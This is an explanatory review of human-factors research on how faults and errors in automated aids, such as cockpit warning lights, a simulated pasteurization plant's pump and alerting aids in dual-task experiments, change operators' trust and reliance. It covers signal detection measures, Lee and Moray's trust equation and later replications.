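# How different perturbations to an automated system change operators' reliance on it

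## What reliance is and what counts as a perturbation

People who fly aircraft, run process plants, screen baggage or read medical scans often work with an automated aid, which controls a process for them or gives them an alert, a diagnosis or a recommendation. A person's reliance on an aid is how far they let it decide or act. Human-factors researchers have studied for decades how reliance changes when an aid goes wrong, usually by deliberately making the aid err and recording what the operator does. A perturbation is a change of this sort to an aid's inputs, outputs, explanations or reliability (the share of cases it gets right), whether an experimenter, a fault or an attacker causes it.

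A cockpit warning light can alert a pilot to ice in the carburettor, which can make the engine fail. Meyer used this example in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) to analyse how people respond to warnings. Suppose the light has been accurate for months. Then a sensor starts to drift, and in one week the light comes on three times when there is no ice. The pilot, who used to turn on the carburettor heat at once, now checks the gauges first. The sensor's drift is the perturbation, and the extra check is a change in reliance.

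### Trust and reliance

The pilot probably also thinks less of the light than before, but that is a change in trust, not reliance. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. It borrows a model from social psychology in which beliefs about the aid shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour, in this case reliance, if circumstances allow. Some authors define trust as the intention, or even as the act of making oneself vulnerable, but then nobody could ask whether a loss of trust changes what people do.

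An operator's trust and intentions do not always determine whether they rely on an aid. Lee and See describe an operator who trusts the aid and means to use it but has no time to switch it on. Conversely, our pilot no longer trusts the light but is descending through cloud with radio calls to answer, and has no attention left for the gauges. While the light stays dark, the pilot carries on as if the carburettor were clean, so reliance has not changed even though trust has fallen. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) also allows that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly.

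Besides workload, operators' confidence in their own skill affects whether their trust in a system leads them to rely on it. Lee and See describe drivers who lost more trust in an imperfect navigation aid, and used it less, in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (2023) adds risk and the surrounding environment to these factors.

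Findings differ on how closely trust and reliance are related. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the reported correlations and found that the average across people was quite low, so those who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) found correlations of 0.59 and 0.67 between rated trust and compliance in its two groups. The review deserves more weight, since this was one experiment with 42 people, but the experiment suggests that the link is strong in some tasks. Either way, an experiment that collects only trust ratings cannot establish that anybody used the aid differently.

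### Hits, misses and false alarms

An alerting aid, such as a light that warns of ice, is right when it comes on and there is ice (a hit) or stays dark and there is none (a correct rejection). It is wrong when it stays dark although there is ice (a miss) or comes on when there is none (a false alarm).

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such decisions, describes the aid by two quantities, sensitivity and threshold. Sensitivity, usually written *d′*, is how well the aid's readings separate ice from no ice. It equals *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The threshold is how much evidence of ice it takes to trigger the light. A better sensor raises sensitivity. Lowering the threshold leaves sensitivity unchanged but produces fewer misses and more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

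The invented counts below show how one ice detector performs at two thresholds in 1,000 checks, 100 of them with ice present. Sensitivity is practically the same in both columns (*d′* is about 3).

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 88 | 59 |
| Misses | 12 | 41 |
| False alarms | 32 | 3 |
| Correct rejections | 868 | 897 |
| Reliability | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 73.3% | 95.2% |
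| Negative predictive value | 98.6% | 95.6% |

In use, the pilot experiences the system's predictive values. The positive predictive value is the probability that an alert is correct, and the negative predictive value is the probability that silence is correct. At the low threshold, 88 of 120 alerts and 868 of 880 silent checks are correct. Raising the threshold makes an alert more likely to be correct, but it also raises the number of times the pilot flies on with ice in the carburettor from 12 to 41.

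Both values also depend on the base rate, which is how often ice forms. If ice is present on 10 checks in 1,000 instead of 100, the same low-threshold detector will produce about 9 hits and 35 false alarms, so only about one alert in five will be correct. Designers often balance false alarms against misses without considering the base rate, and Parasuraman and Riley (1997) blame this oversight for much of the trouble with alarms. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), point out that designers typically choose a low threshold because they assume that misses are worse than false alarms, and that in some air traffic control systems well over half of the alarms may be false.

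### Measures of reliance

An operator can respond to an alerting aid in two situations, and alarm researchers give each response its own name. Compliance is acting on an alert when the aid gives one. Reliance, in the narrow sense that Meyer introduced, is acting as if all is well when the aid gives no alert. Since the same word also serves for the whole phenomenon, it is safer to call the narrow sense reliance during silence. According to *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), the two are somewhat independent and different factors affect them. That is plausible from the table alone, because false alarms spoil the alerts and misses spoil the silence. (Experiments that vary false alarms and misses separately put this to the test.)

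The simplest way to measure compliance and reliance is to count how often the operator's answer matches the aid's. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* computes compliance as the share of the aid's "target present" reports to which the screener answers "Bag not OK", and reliance as the share of its "target absent" reports to which the screener answers "Bag OK". The weakness of this method is that it counts screeners as compliant even when they spot a knife unaided and would have stopped the bag anyway.

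*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) avoids this problem by using a baseline. People also have a threshold, a cut-off for how much evidence they need before they act. The experimenters estimated each person's cut-off without the aid, then with it, separately for cases with and without an alert. The shift from the unaided cut-off measures how much the alert, or its absence, influenced the person. Comparing the aided cut-off with the best possible one for that aid suggests whether the person relies on it too much or too little.

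Response time is another possible measure of reliance. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021) interprets a quick response to an alert as trust and a slow one as a wish to check first. But in Wickens and Colcombe's setting, an aid predicts whether two aircraft will come too close, and the evidence improves as the aircraft approach each other. A pilot who waits may simply be making a better decision.

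Reliance is harder to observe when the aid is silent, because the pilot does nothing visible with it. Experimenters therefore often add a second task, such as keeping a cursor on a target with a joystick. Pilots who suspect the aid will miss problems keep checking the gauges, so they track the target less well than pilots who count on the warning light. A lower alert threshold reduces misses, which should help tracking, but it also produces more alerts, which interrupt tracking. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that these opposing effects explain why earlier results on the second task were ambiguous.

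Some aids act instead of alerting. For a controller that runs a pump, the usual measure of reliance is time in automatic mode, the share of the session during which the operator leaves the controller on. After a fault, an operator who has switched to manual control can no longer see how the automatic controller would perform, and so may never find out that it works again. Lee and See think this may be one reason trust does not fully recover.

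For aids that give advice on one case after another, most experimenters ask for the person's own answer first, then show the advice and ask for a final answer. Raees and Papangelis define two measures that fit this procedure:

- The agreement fraction is the number of final decisions that match the advice, divided by all decisions.
- The switch fraction is the number of times that the person changed to the aid's answer, divided by the number of cases where the two first disagreed.

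Suppose a doctor judges 100 scans as healthy or diseased and initially disagrees with the aid on 30. The doctor then switches to the aid's answer on 12 of those 30 and keeps every answer that the aid shares. The agreement fraction is 82% (82 of 100 final answers match the aid's), and the switch fraction is 40% (12 of 30). Neither fraction measures whether the doctor was right to switch.

### Too much and too little

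Appropriate reliance means following the aid when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following it when it is wrong, and underreliance is overriding it when it is right. In the doctor example, suppose the aid was right in 20 of the 30 disagreements and the doctor was right in the other 10. If 10 of the doctor's 12 switches were in cases where the aid was right, the doctor accepted half of the good corrections and resisted 8 of the 10 bad ones. If only 2 of the switches were in those cases, the doctor rejected 18 of the 20 good corrections and accepted all 10 bad ones. The agreement and switch fractions are the same in both scenarios.

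In some of the 70 cases where doctor and aid agreed from the start, both will be wrong. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, these cases count as overreliance. The appropriateness view excludes them because the doctor made the mistake before seeing any advice, so the answers may merely overlap. It covers only cases where the person and the aid initially disagreed, and is measured by the share of wrong answers that people corrected after correct advice and the share of right answers that they kept despite incorrect advice. Of the 22 papers in their review, ten took the traditional view and ten the appropriateness view, so two published rates of "overreliance" may not measure the same thing. The appropriateness view seems better suited to studying perturbations because it isolates cases where the advice could have made a difference.

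Older work on automation distinguishes misuse from disuse. Parasuraman and Riley define misuse as overreliance that can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions, and disuse as the neglect or underuse of an aid, commonly caused by false alarms. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Misuse often goes with overtrust (trust that exceeds what the aid can do) and disuse with distrust, but not always, for the reasons above.

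A single wrong outcome does not prove misuse. A pilot who obeys every alert from the low-threshold detector will turn on the carburettor heat needlessly 32 times. Each time, the engine loses a little power, but ignoring an alert could lead to engine failure. Obeying every alert is therefore a sensible policy, even though scoring each case separately would count 32 instances of overreliance. Lee and See likewise accept that relying on an imperfect aid can be appropriate when it will sometimes lead to a wrong result.

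### How perturbations differ

The most obvious property of a perturbation is its size, such as how many of the light's signals are wrong or how far a pump departs from the rate the operator set. Predictability also matters. Lee and See report that a small fault with erratic results can damage trust more than a large constant error, presumably because an operator can learn to correct for the constant one.

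A perturbation's duration is separate from its size. After an acute fault, the aid regains its old capability, as when a mechanic replaces the drifting sensor. A chronic fault, such as a software bug, persists. Perturbations also differ in timing. The same week of false alarms may come when a pilot has just started using the light or after it has worked well for a year.

Errors also differ in direction and location. An alerting aid can give false alarms or miss events, and a controller can do too much or too little. When the error is in one cockpit instrument, such as the ice light, the pilot may or may not also doubt others, such as the fuel gauge beside it.

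Perturbations also differ in visibility, the operator's chance of noticing that anything is wrong. The pilot who checks the gauges after an alert will discover a false alarm within seconds, but may never learn that the system missed ice if the ice melts unnoticed. Errors are obvious on cases the operator finds easy. A persuasive explanation can make wrong advice look sound.

Finally, the cause may be accidental or hostile. A worn sensor's errors don't depend on what the pilot is doing, while an attacker can choose to act when the pilot is least able to check. The operator's belief about the cause also seems to matter. Lee and See cite an experiment in which sabotage affected trust differently from hardware or software failure.

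Average reliability reduces all of this to one percentage and loses too much information. It is 95.6% in both columns of the table, although one pilot can't trust the alerts and the other can't safely rely on silence. The same can happen with real designs. Wickens and Colcombe's two-level alerts were correct on 60 of 80 aircraft at either threshold, but their counts imply that at the higher threshold alerts were correct 78% of the time and silence 71%, while at the lower threshold the figures were 72% and 82%. The average also doesn't show whether 44 errors were spread over a year or all happened in one month.

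Lee and See concluded that no single level of reliability predicts distrust and disuse of an aid, because the effect of a failure depends on when it happens, how serious its consequences are and what the operator expected. The estimates they collected of the reliability at which trust starts to fall steeply included 90%, 70% and 60%.

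## Faults of different size and duration in a simulated pasteurization plant

How much a fault changes operators' reliance on automation may depend on the fault's size and duration. Studying both requires automation that can fail by degrees and operators who use it long enough to change their habits. Bonnie Muir, John Lee and Neville Moray met both requirements in the late 1980s and early 1990s by having people run a small, computer-simulated pasteurization plant. Later theories of trust in automation draw heavily on their findings.

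### The plant

Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, reprogrammed the plant to repeat Muir's work. In this simulation, raw milk flows into a main vat, and a pump sends it through a heater to a three-way valve, which sorts it by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 °C goes to the output vat as finished product. Hotter milk has burned and goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the main vat. The operator's score is the share of the milk leaving the main vat that ends up pasteurized.

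The operator adjusts the heating steam by hand but can run the pump in manual or automatic mode. In manual mode the operator types in a target rate, while in automatic mode a controller matches the rate to the flow of raw milk into the plant. Operators can't ignore the pump, because the plant shuts down if the main vat runs empty. They can switch modes whenever they like, so researchers measure reliance by the time spent in automatic mode. John Lee and Moray's version processed orange juice instead of milk and had three automatic controllers.

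### How the faults worked

Lee and Moray's operators ran the plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial, according to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*. On some trials, the plant delivered a value that differed from the one the operator had asked for, by an average of 15, 20, 30 or 35%. Some faults were transient, and others continued from trial to trial.

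Those percentages were only means. *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998) includes a later comment from Moray, who explained that each fault consisted of a constant error plus random variation. These experiments therefore cannot separate the effect of a fault's size from that of its predictability.

In experiments published in 1996, Muir and Moray varied constant and random errors separately and distinguished faults in the pump from faults in its display. Jieun Lee copied this design. In her version, the pump meets a new target exactly, runs 10% above it every time, or misses it by a random error whose standard deviation is 2% of the target. The display likewise shows the true flow, a figure 10% above it, or a figure with random error. Combining each pump behavior with each display behavior gives nine versions of the plant.

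Suppose the operator sets the pump to 20 litres a second, and either the pump or the display, but not both, has the constant error. The display shows 22 in both cases, but the pump delivers 22 if the error is in the pump and 20 if it is in the display. The vat drains too fast only when the error is in the pump, and the operator has to watch the vat to find that out.

### An equation for trust

Lee and Moray turned their operators' ratings into an equation that gives trust on one trial from trust, faults and performance on that trial and the one before. In Raeth and Reising's reprint it reads:

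trust(*t*) = 0.570 trust(*t*−1) − 0.740 fault(*t*) + 0.740(0.400) fault(*t*−1) + 0.062 performance(*t*) − 0.062(0.210) performance(*t*−1)

Here *t* is the current trial and *t*−1 the previous one. Trust runs from 1 to 10 and performance from 0 to 100. The fault term is coded 0 for no fault and 1, 2, 3 and 4 for mean faults of 15, 20, 30 and 35%. Lee and Moray estimated the coefficients by time-series analysis. They included only one earlier trial in the model because going back two or three did not improve the fit.

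The 2023 review gives the same equation with letters in place of the coefficients and an added term for random noise, so it supports the form of the reprinted equation but not its coefficients. Lee and Moray both reviewed Raeth and Reising's report, which is some reassurance about the coefficients. The review and the reprint differ slightly on the fault term, which the review describes as the occurrence of a fault and the reprint as a code for the fault's size.

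In the equation, trust settles at about 9.1 if performance is held at 80 and there are no faults. We can then introduce a 35% fault (code 4), either for one trial or from that trial onwards.

| Trial | Trust, one-off fault | Trust, continuing fault |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 1 (fault begins) | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 5.1 |
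| In the long run | 9.1 | 5.0 |

A one-off fault and a continuing fault have the same effect on the first trial, because the operator cannot yet know which kind it is. The one-off fault then loses most of its effect within a single trial, while the continuing fault keeps lowering trust by smaller and smaller amounts. A continuing fault eventually lowers trust by 4.13 points, 2.96 of them at the start.

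The previous trial's fault has a plus sign because it offsets part of the drop in trust that the first term carries over, not because an old fault raises trust. The operator enters trial 2 with trust of 6.2, which rises to 8.6 with this term but would rise only to 7.4 without it. Once a fault had ended, operators' trust recovered faster than the carryover in their ratings alone would suggest.

The equation also puts size and duration on a single scale. Because it is linear, one trial at code 4 reduces trust, summed over all later trials, by as much as four trials at code 1. But this result depends on the codes, which treat the change from no fault to 15% as one step, the same as the change from 15% to 20%. Operators in the pasteurization experiments seem to have reacted strongly to small errors and become less sensitive as errors grew, which evenly spaced codes cannot represent. The equation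 is therefore least believable when it equates a large, short fault with a small, long one.

Real faults also spoil the product, so holding performance at 80 understates how far trust falls. If the same fault cuts performance to 60, trust drops to 4.9 on the first trial instead of 6.2, and if the fault continues, trust falls towards 2.7 instead of 5.0.

Changes in performance may also explain a finding that the table seems to contradict. Jieun Lee reports that Lee and Moray found trust was lowest when a fault first appeared and could grow again even while the fault continued. The equation never produces this recovery if performance stays constant. But if performance falls to 60 on the first faulty trial and the operator then restores it to 80 by learning to work around the fault, trust goes from 4.9 to 5.2 and settles near 5.0. This recovery is small, but it is in the direction Lee and Moray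 found, and it comes from the operator's adaptation rather than any change in the aid.

Another of their findings fits the equation less well. Jieun Lee also reports that trust did not return to its earlier level after a fault, whereas in the equation it always does if performance recovers. The equation includes only one previous trial, so it cannot represent a lasting loss of trust. It also implies that, with no faults and perfect performance, trust would settle at 11.4 on a scale with a maximum of 10. The equation is best treated as a summary of how ratings changed within the range of conditions that Lee and Moray tried. The 2023 review is similarly cautious, and objects that nobody has tested or explained why trust should be a linear sum of these particular quantities.

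### Stretching the equation to cover pilots

Raeth and Reising wanted to predict how much work a combat pilot would hand over to an automated aid. Lee and Moray's equation was the best starting point they could find, and they changed it in three ways.

First, they replaced the previous trial with a weighted average over a longer history. The weights decline gradually with time for an experienced pilot and steeply for an inexperienced one, whose average therefore depends mostly on the latest events. Second, they extended the fault codes to run continuously from 0 to 5, where 5 means complete failure. Third, they added danger, defined as the probability that circumstances could cause injury or death multiplied by the probability that the hazardous event occurs. The ceiling to which trust can recover falls with greater danger, worse recent performance and larger recent faults.

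The new model was then applied to an imaginary three-hour ground-attack mission. Two faults, one on entering the target area and one on leaving it, reduced the experienced pilot's trust to 46% of its maximum and then 45%, and the inexperienced pilot's to 45% and then 42%. Seven faults reduced trust to 19% for the experienced pilot and 14% for the inexperienced one. The inexperienced pilot's trust still returned to 90% sooner after the seven faults, because that pilot's shorter memory also meant forgetting failures more quickly.

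None of these numbers came from pilots. Raeth and Reising acknowledge that data do not support their extension of the fault scale, which puts everything from 35% to 100% into the last step. John Lee advised them to set code 5 at 45%, closer to the faults he had tested, but they kept it at 100% because they needed a value for total failure. As for the longer memory, Lee and Moray had looked for effects from earlier trials and found only noise. Their operators were novices, so experts may remember more, as Raeth and Reising assume, but that would have to be tested.

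### Why trust alone does not predict use

An operator's trust in the automatic controller does not by itself determine whether they rely on it. In the plant, the only alternative is to run the pump by hand, so the sensible choice also depends on how well the operator could do that. Suppose a fault lowers two operators' trust to 6 out of 10. One rates their own ability to control the pump at 4 and stays in automatic mode, while the other rates it at 8 and switches to manual.

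John Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, tested this idea in four experiments. The first examined only trust and found that the effects of both transient and continuing faults spread over several trials. In the second, operators rated both their trust and their self-confidence in manual control. A time-series model that combined the two ratings with each operator's bias explained 60.9 to 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the automatic controllers. The third experiment gave a similar result with different faults.

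These figures are high for human behaviour, but they do not measure the effect of trust and self-confidence alone, because the model also includes each operator's bias towards one mode. In the third experiment, those biases corresponded to the operators' general attitudes towards automation. Recording who prefers manual control can by itself account for a good deal of the variance. The dissertation still establishes that changes in reliance followed the ratings of trust and self-confidence together, across more than one set of faults. In its fourth experiment, operators also monitored automation more often when they did not trust it, a change in reliance that time in automatic mode would not capture.

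The later paper *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) models the choice between modes more explicitly. In its model, the operator's preference drifts towards automatic or manual control, depending on which seems more capable. The operator changes mode only when this preference crosses one of two thresholds.

A simplified version shows why a brief fault can have either no effect on reliance or a long one. It defines preference as trust minus self-confidence and uses the trust values from the table above, with invented self-confidence ratings and invented switching thresholds of +1 and −1. An operator with a self-confidence of 7 starts with a preference of +2.1. A one-off fault lowers it to −0.8, which is still above the lower threshold, so the operator stays in automatic mode throughout. If the fault continues, the preference falls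 to −1.4 on the second trial and the operator takes over.

If the operator's self-confidence is 8, the one-off fault lowers the preference to −1.8 and the operator switches to manual at once. On the next trial trust is back to 8.6, but the preference is only +0.6, so the operator stays in manual. The preference passes +1 again on the fourth trial after the fault. The operator therefore gives up the automatic controller for several trials, although the fault lasted only one and trust mostly recovered on the next.

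This calculation is optimistic because it assumes trust can recover while the operator is not using the controller. Gao and Lee distinguish aids that people can observe whether or not they use them, such as a radar display, from aids that reveal their capability only in use, such as the automatic sorter on a photocopier. In their model, an operator's belief about an aid moves towards its true capability when information about it is available, and drifts back towards their initial belief when it is not. An operator who has stopped using the controller will therefore eventually try it again if their initial opinion of it was high, but may not if it was low.

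What the fault affects also matters. The operator in Gao and Lee's model weighs the possibility of a fault in the automation against that of a fault that compromises manual control, and only the first is a reason to take over. If a pump delivers 10% too much whether the operator or the automation sets the target, the operator has no reason to change modes.

### Repeating the experiment thirty years later

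Jieun Lee recruited twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan. They each completed 8 to 17 training sessions and had to score over 80% on their last four runs before continuing. Each then worked on all nine combinations of pump and display error, one per session, with four runs in each. After every run they rated their trust in the pump on a 100-point scale. Three students crashed the plant by letting the main vat run empty, which left nine for the analysis.

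The table gives the mean trust rating for each plant, followed by the share of time in automatic mode.

| Pump | Honest display | Constant display error | Variable display error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 83.8; 64% | 82.5; 65% | 74.7; 63% |
| Constant error | 80.2; 68% | 75.9; 60% | 72.8; 63% |
| Variable error | 84.9; 64% | 78.6; 64% | 77.4; 64% |

A display with random errors lowered trust by about 8 points compared with an accurate one (75 against 83), and the difference was barely statistically significant. Errors in the pump itself had no significant overall effect, although Muir and Moray had found one. Trust was highest in a plant whose pump had random errors. These operators' trust had little resolution, Lee and See's term for how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability.

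Reliance changed even less, with time in automatic mode staying between 60% and 68% in all nine plants. One interaction between pump, display and run was statistically significant, mainly because use of automatic mode fell to 43% in the third run with two constant errors, but a Bayesian analysis of the same data favoured no interaction. The averages also combine operators who behaved differently. Three used only manual control and three used only automatic control, so two-thirds of the group never changed their reliance, whatever the fault.

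There are several reasons not to conclude that operators are indifferent to the type of fault. The constant error was 10% and the random error had a standard deviation of 2%, so the faults differed in size as well as type. At the default rate of 20 litres a second, the random errors were typically less than half a litre a second. The original plant may have run at 80 litres a second, where the same percentages would have been easier to see. Nine of the twelve operators noticed that something was wrong, but they could not say whether the pump or the display was at fault. The experimenters had also warned the operators that equipment problems might make either mode less effective. The error was in the pump's response to a target, so it may well have affected manual control too, in which case switching modes would not have helped.

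Pump errors affected the product, with scores averaging about 91% under the constant pump error and about 95% in the other two conditions. Jieun Lee suggests that trust held up under random pump errors because operators cared a great deal about their scores, which those errors hardly affected. This agrees with Lee and Moray's equation, in which performance has a separate role.

The results differed most from the original in how much people used the automation. The Japanese students left the pump in automatic mode 63.9% of the time, against 11.67% for Muir and Moray's operators. The reported *t* value for this difference is enormous (50.20), but the numbers fit a comparison of nine plant averages from each experiment, not of individual people. The plant averages barely vary, even though individuals ranged from never using the automatic mode to always using it. With so few people, the difference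 is much less certain than such a high *t* value suggests, though it is large enough to take seriously.

Jieun Lee offers two explanations. Automation was far more familiar in 2018 than in 1989, so people may be more willing to hand over control. Alternatively, the students may have lost confidence in themselves because they found manual control hard in their first practice sessions. In interviews, they did say they expected the automatic mode to score better. John Lee's work would suggest the second explanation. The experiment cannot show which is right, because the country, language, software and default settings differed as well as the decade.

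### How trust develops

The replication mainly tested a different claim, about what people base their trust on as they get to know a machine. Muir had adapted a theory of close personal relationships in which trust rests first on predictability (the partner behaves consistently), then on dependability (the partner is the kind of person one can count on) and finally on faith (the partner will come through in situations that have not arisen yet). She expected operators to go through the same stages, but she and Moray found the reverse. Faith was the best predictor of overall trust at the start, followed by dependability and then predictability. Operators seemed to trust the machine first and look for evidence afterwards.

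Jieun Lee found that dependability was the best predictor of overall trust at all four points she examined, from the first use of the automatic pump to the end of a session in the error-free plant, so her results fit neither order. On its own, dependability accounted for 86% to 92% of the variance in overall trust, while faith accounted for 26% to 69%. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) is a journal article that evidently reports the same experiment, so the two publications count as one replication.

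A second study in the dissertation used the same plant with engineering undergraduates, this time balanced by gender. Dependability again predicted trust best at most points, although faith became the best predictor once the students felt they understood how all the subsystems worked. They too used the automatic pump heavily. Long, Lee and colleagues ran two more experiments with the reprogrammed plant and did not reproduce the original sequence either (*Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, 2022).

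Repeated failures to find the original order are good evidence that it is not a general law. The evidence for dependability as a replacement is weaker. Each regression in the first replication used data from nine people, and at two of the four points their ratings of dependability and predictability were too closely correlated for the analysis to separate them properly. The questionnaire's wording may also have favored dependability, because it asked how far the operator could count on the pump to do its job, which is similar to asking how far the operator trusts it.

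FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, runs an online atlas of replications. Its entry for *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* lists the 2021 study as a failed replication. The label is fair for three results: the order in which trust develops, the effect of pump errors on trust, and the finding that competence matters more to trust than responsibility. In this plant, competence meant producing the requested flow, and responsibility meant keeping up the volume in the main vat. Responsibility was the better predictor of trust in eight of the nine plants in the replication.

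The label fits the link between trust and reliance less well. Muir and Moray reported a high positive correlation between trust in the automation and use of it. In the replication this correlation was weaker, at 0.31, and operators who trusted the pump more also intervened by hand less often (a correlation of −0.48). The significance tests treat 324 ratings from nine people as independent, so they overstate the evidence for even this weaker relationship. Because six of the nine people never changed modes, most of the correlation with use must come from differences between people, so it is weak evidence of whether one person relies less on the pump when that person's trust falls.

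The replicated design does not test Lee and Moray's equation or their results on transient and continuing faults. A faulty pump stays faulty for a whole session, and the next session uses a different plant. No fault starts and stops during otherwise normal running, so the design cannot show trust falling and recovering. Jieun Lee's conclusion that the occurrence and type of failure have only a small effect on trust in process control concerns faults that were present from the start of a session, most of them slight. A 35% fault that appears without warning on a plant that has worked well for days is a different experience for the operator, and so far the evidence on it comes from Lee and Moray's own experiments.

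## False alarms compared with misses

The pump controllers in the pasteurization plant could be wrong by any amount, whereas a warning light can be wrong in only two ways, by giving a false alarm or by missing a real problem. Meyer's distinction between compliance with alerts and reliance on silence implies that each kind of error should affect only one of these behaviours. False alarms should make operators less willing to act on an alert, and misses should make them less willing to count on silence.

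The prediction follows from what an ideal operator would do. Suppose that flying on with ice in the carburettor is nine times as bad as turning on the heat needlessly. The pilot should then turn on the heat whenever the probability of ice exceeds 10%. That probability is the positive predictive value when the light is on and one minus the negative predictive value when it is off, so the pilot needs only one of the two values in each case. For the low-threshold detector described earlier, the probabilities are 73.3% and 1.4%, so the pilot should heat the carburettor only when the light comes on.

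False alarms mainly reduce the share of alerts that are correct, and misses mainly reduce the share of silences that are correct. Each kind of error also slightly changes the other share, because a false alarm replaces a correct silence and a miss replaces a correct alert. This does not happen if an aid makes only one kind of error.

Real pilots may not reason like this. A pilot tired of false alarms could decide that the warning light is unreliable and watch the gauges all the time, even when the light is off. This extra checking would worsen performance on a second task.

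### An experiment with one kind of error at a time

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) gave 32 students at the University of Illinois two tasks of equal priority on one screen. In the upper half, the students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target. In the lower half, they watched a gauge and pressed a key if its value left a safe range.

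The experimenters deliberately made the gauge hard to read. A bar showed thousands, a needle showed hundreds, and two boxes gave a target value and a tolerance, such as 5500 and 800. The student had to combine the bar and needle readings, work out the safe range, here 4700 to 6300, and remember it. The target and tolerance changed at the start of every 30-second trial. Half of the trials contained a failure, which began 5 to 12 seconds in and lasted until the student reported it or the trial ended. A green or red flash at the end of the trial showed whether the student's answer was right.

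Each student completed 20 practice trials and 80 test trials in one of four groups. One group had no aid, and the other three each had an aid that said "one" when it detected a failure. The table gives each aid's record over the 80 test trials.

| | Perfect aid | False-alarm aid | Miss aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| Misses | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| False alarms | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Correct rejections | 40 | 8 | 40 |
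| Reliability | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Positive predictive value | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Negative predictive value | 100% | 100% | 56% |

Both flawed aids were right on 48 of the 80 trials, a reliability of 60%. The false-alarm aid gave 72 alerts, of which 40 were correct, and it was right all eight times it stayed silent. The miss aid was right all eight times it gave an alert, but only 40 of the 72 times it stayed silent. The experimenters told the students in advance which kind of error to expect.

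Students with the false-alarm aid therefore had no need to look for failures until the aid alerted them. If false alarms affect only compliance, these students should have tracked the ball as well as students with the perfect aid while both aids were silent. If false alarms lower trust in the aid as a whole, the students should have kept checking the gauge and tracked worse. Dixon and colleagues measured tracking only from the start of each trial to the first failure or false alarm, so no alert could have interrupted it.

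Mean tracking error during these silent periods was 243 with the false-alarm aid and 182 with the miss aid. Dixon and colleagues report errors of 98 without an aid and 131 with the perfect aid, but they also say the perfect aid improved tracking. Lower error is better, so they probably swapped these two figures. A swap would not affect the main result, because 243 is far above both.

The false-alarm group also tracked significantly worse than the perfect-aid group on trials that had neither a failure nor an alert. It did not differ significantly from the miss group. False alarms thus disrupted tracking when the aid was silent about as much as misses did, and possibly more, which contradicts half of Meyer's prediction.

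False alarms slowed students' responses to correct alerts, but misses did not. After a correct alert, students responded in 0.37 seconds on average with the aid that produced misses and 0.41 seconds with the perfect aid. Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds, longer than the 0.91 seconds that unaided students needed on the corresponding trials.

### What the students' answers add

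Tracking and response times suggest that false alarms did more harm than misses. The students' answers are less one-sided. This table shows how often they agreed with the aid, depending on what it did.

| | Correct alert | False alarm | Correct silence | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect aid | 96% | – | 93% | – |
| False-alarm aid | 93% | 35% | 92% | – |
| Miss aid | 100% | – | 82% | 5% |

Students with the false-alarm aid agreed with it on 92% of the trials where it was correctly silent, almost the same rate as students with the perfect aid, though each student had only eight such trials. The harm from false alarms showed up only in the tracking task, so researchers who recorded only answers would have concluded that false alarms don't reduce reliance on the aid when it is silent.

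The rates also imply that students agreed with 67% of the false-alarm aid's alerts but only 48% of the miss aid's silences, although both were correct 56% of the time. By this measure, misses reduced students' dependence on the aid more than false alarms did. Like all agreement rates, these include some answers that students would have given without an aid.

Detection sensitivity (*d′*) for the students' final answers was 3.03 without an aid, 3.20 with the perfect aid, 2.61 with the miss aid and 2.04 with the false-alarm aid. Students with the false-alarm aid accepted about 11 of its 32 false alarms, so they reported a failure on roughly 30% of normal trials, against 18% in the miss group. They still reported 93% of real failures. Their loss of accuracy came mostly from believing false alarms, which is too much compliance. The well-known "cry wolf" effect, in which false alarms cause people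 to ignore true alerts, appeared here as delay.

Both flawed aids were also far worse than the students at detecting failures. Dixon and colleagues adjusted perfect scores by assuming half an error, and with the same adjustment each flawed aid has a *d′* of about 1.4. Students would have detected failures better by ignoring the aid. The experiment is therefore a good test of how people react to each kind of error, but it is a poor guide to aids that anyone would install.

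### Why false alarms might affect silence

Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations. One is that frequent voice alerts may be disruptive in themselves. The false-alarm aid spoke on 72 trials, compared with 40 for the perfect aid and 8 for the miss aid. Another is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. A student who checks the gauge after a false alarm discovers the error at once, but may not discover a miss until the red flash at the end of the trial, if at all. Frequent, obvious errors could give students the impression that the aid is generally bad, even if they don't keep track of which signals are wrong.

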